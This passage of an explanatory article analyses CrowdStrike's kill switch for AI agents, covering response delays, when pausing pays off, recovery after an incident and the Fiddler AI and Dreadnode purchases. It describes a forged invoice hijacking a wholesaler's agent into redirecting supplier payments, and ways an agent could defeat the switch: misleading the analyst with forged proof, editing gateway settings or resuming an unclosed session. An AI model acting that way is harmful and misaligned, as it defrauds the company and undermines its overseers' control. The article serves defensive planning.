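A company can also slow an agent down, since many gateways can limit how often an agent sends requests. A limit does less harm than a stop if the alert turns out to be false. If the wholesaler's gateway had slowed the agent to two actions a minute as soon as the alert arrived, the agent would have taken 40 actions before the alert and 21 after it, for a total of 61. But a limit on model requests wouldn't slow a script that was already running.

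The formula counts every action equally, but sometimes one action does nearly all the damage. The agent that CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw sharing company files through a public repository needed only one upload to do it. No administrator could have used a switch in time to prevent it. To stop such an upload, the company needs software that refuses it automatically or an agent that lacks permission to make it.

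### The cost of a wrongful stop

If delay is so expensive, a company might prefer to stop every suspicious agent at once and investigate afterwards. Whether it should depends on how often the alerts are right. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm that an immediate pause would prevent if it is, and *W* the cost of pausing an agent that was doing nothing wrong. On average, pausing first is worthwhile when

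*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose one alert in a hundred is real, as in the earlier example of false alarms. Pausing the agent on every alert is then worthwhile if the pause would prevent more than 99 times as much damage in a real incident as it causes in a false alarm. If pausing a coding agent for ten minutes wastes $20 of a developer's time, a real incident would have to do more than $1,980 of damage in those ten minutes. Stolen cloud credentials could easily cost more than that, so the company should probably pause first.

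If stopping a payments agent for ten minutes cost $50,000, the harm prevented would have to exceed $4.95 million to justify the stop. The company would do better to look at the evidence first. If the evidence raised the chance of a real incident to one in two, the threshold would fall to $50,000.

Because the launch version of the switch blocks a whole model or provider, *W* includes the loss from stopping every other agent that uses it. The larger loss also makes an administrator hesitate, which lengthens the decision time. A switch that could stop a single agent would therefore shorten the decision time, even if the switch itself worked no faster.

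The company can make some of these decisions before an incident. It could sort its agents by how much a ten-minute pause would cost, let analysts stop the low-cost group on suspicion, and set a time limit for the high-cost group. It would also need a way to take orders and make payments while the high-cost agents are off. An administrator is unlikely to risk a shutdown during an attack if nobody has tested one beforehand.

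False alarms also cause a problem that the formula leaves out. People who get ninety-nine false alerts for every real one start to dismiss alerts quickly, and eventually they dismiss a real one.

### Can an agent or an attacker defeat the switch?

In his post on X, Kurtz wrote that the switch sits outside the model, "where an agent can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out". That location is an advantage over a rule in the agent's instructions, which a manipulated agent might ignore.

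Still, each of Kurtz's three claims needs a qualification. An agent can't argue with a gateway, but it can influence the person who operates the switch. If an analyst asks the wholesaler's agent why it is changing bank details, it may reply that the suppliers asked for the changes and produce the forged invoice as proof, so the analyst should check with the suppliers.

The agent can't change the block unless it has permission to change the gateway's settings, which an agent that manages a company's servers might have. If an administrator lifts the block without first closing the agent's session, the agent can continue where it left off.

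Placing the switch outside the model also addresses much of Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik's worry about compromised agents, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the gateway or an administrator's account.

Subin also mentions critics who think an emergency stop is far too complicated to build across many systems, data centres and complex models. Their objection seems to apply mainly to shutting down the models themselves, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. It is easier for a company to stop its own agents, but still difficult if they run on several providers' servers. CrowdStrike doesn't claim to have finished this work. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, quotes Michael Devins, a product marketing director at CrowdStrike, who calls the switch "the first step" towards coordinated containment.

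Nobody has yet published a record of how the switch performs in live use. The analysts in the CSO Online article that Slashdot quotes find it promising but expect to learn how effective it is only after companies have used it extensively. They also warn against treating it as a complete solution and recommend combining it with tools that find unauthorised agents and monitor the rest. Radauskas (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents* that experts want detection to come first. In its review, NAND Research had called Guardian a strong offering but added that independent security teams still needed to test CrowdStrike's claims against real attacks.

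A useful record would include the failures. If CrowdStrike reported only that customers had stopped a thousand agents, a buyer couldn't tell how many of those agents were harmless, or how many others had finished their work before anyone noticed. The audit trail should hold the times of the commands, so customers could compare them with the times of the alerts and the agents' last actions and get real figures for the delay formula.

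### Recovering after a stop

Kaushik calls the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She says it may prevent further actions but won't necessarily reverse what the agent has already done, such as accessing data, changing systems, sending messages or starting transactions. CrowdStrike hasn't claimed otherwise, and the airbag comparison more or less implies the same limit. But a manager who hears "you stay in control" may not expect a week of repairs afterward.

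At the wholesaler, the 250 actions might consist of 60 supplier records the agent opened, 150 where it changed the bank details, 36 emails to suppliers and four payments to the attacker. The company should deal with the payments first, because the bank may be able to recall them if the company reports them quickly. It should also hold all other payments to the 150 suppliers, since its accounting software will now send their money to the attacker even if the agent isn't running.

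The bank details are fairly easy to repair if the software keeps a history of changes. Reversing the agent's changes one at a time is better than restoring the whole database from last night's backup, which would be simpler but would erase everything staff had entered since. This requires a reliable list of the agent's changes. Guardian's records could help produce that list, although a change inside a SaaS application may appear only in the application's own log.

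The company can't unsend the 36 emails, so it has to tell the suppliers which message to ignore, preferably by phone, because they now have good reason to distrust its emails. It also has to find out whether the contents of the 60 opened records left the company. If they did, it may have a legal duty to report the breach, and it will have to replace any passwords or keys in the records.

Before restarting the agent, someone has to save the evidence, close the old session and remove the forged invoice. If the invoice is still in the inbox, the agent may read it again. The company could then test the agent on a copy of the records, with the same kind of forged invoice, and return it to work with fewer permissions. For example, it could perhaps read the bank details but need a person's approval to change them. Someone also has to check the legitimate work that the stop interrupted, because some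 updates may be half finished.

A company can make much of this easier by delaying the actions that are hardest to undo. The wholesaler's incident lasted 12.5 minutes. If the wholesaler had held every outgoing payment and email for 15 minutes, it could have cancelled all 40 after stopping the agent. That delay would have helped the wholesaler more than an instant kill switch, though staff would find the wait annoying and some businesses couldn't accept it.

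### What Fiddler AI and Dreadnode would add

CrowdStrike announced the switch alongside its purchases of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, which could support the parts of Kurtz's promise that the switch does not cover. CrowdStrike (2026) wants Fiddler AI to let companies see what each agent did, understand why, and prove that it stayed within its task. Dreadnode looks for weaknesses in agents before companies put them to work.

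Fiddler would help most with the decision and the recovery. Its software traces an agent's reasoning across several steps and creates records for auditors. At the wholesaler, a good trace would link the changed bank details to the forged invoice, so the administrator might not need ten minutes to find out whether finance had ordered the changes. The trace would also help staff list the damage. Tracing might not work equally well for every agent, though. Otto reports that Fiddler works with LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK, which developers mainly use to build their own agents. CrowdStrike also promises to track third-party and coding agents, but their makers may expose less of the reasoning.

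Deutscher writes that developers can also use Fiddler before an agent runs, to try different models and settings and choose the least risky combination. In production, Fiddler's Centor models filter harmful prompts and outputs. Fiddler says this adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request, so an agent that makes 50 requests would take less than four seconds longer. An automatic filter like this could stop some harmful actions without waiting for a person, though it would also produce false alarms.

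Dreadnode could reduce the number of incidents that need the kill switch. It runs simulated attacks against an agent and the MCP servers that connect the agent to its tools, then ranks the weaknesses by severity. CrowdStrike plans to use the results for recommendations in Falcon Guardian. If the wholesaler had tested its agent with forged invoices, it might have discovered the problem before any supplier did. A test that finds no weaknesses would be less conclusive, because an attacker may try something that Dreadnode didn't, and the company may change the agent's model or tools after the test.

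CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed what it is paying, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash and the rest in shares that it hands over in stages. When it announced the signed agreements on 3 November, it expected to complete both purchases, subject to the usual approvals, and make both products generally available in the financial quarter that ends on 31 January 2027.
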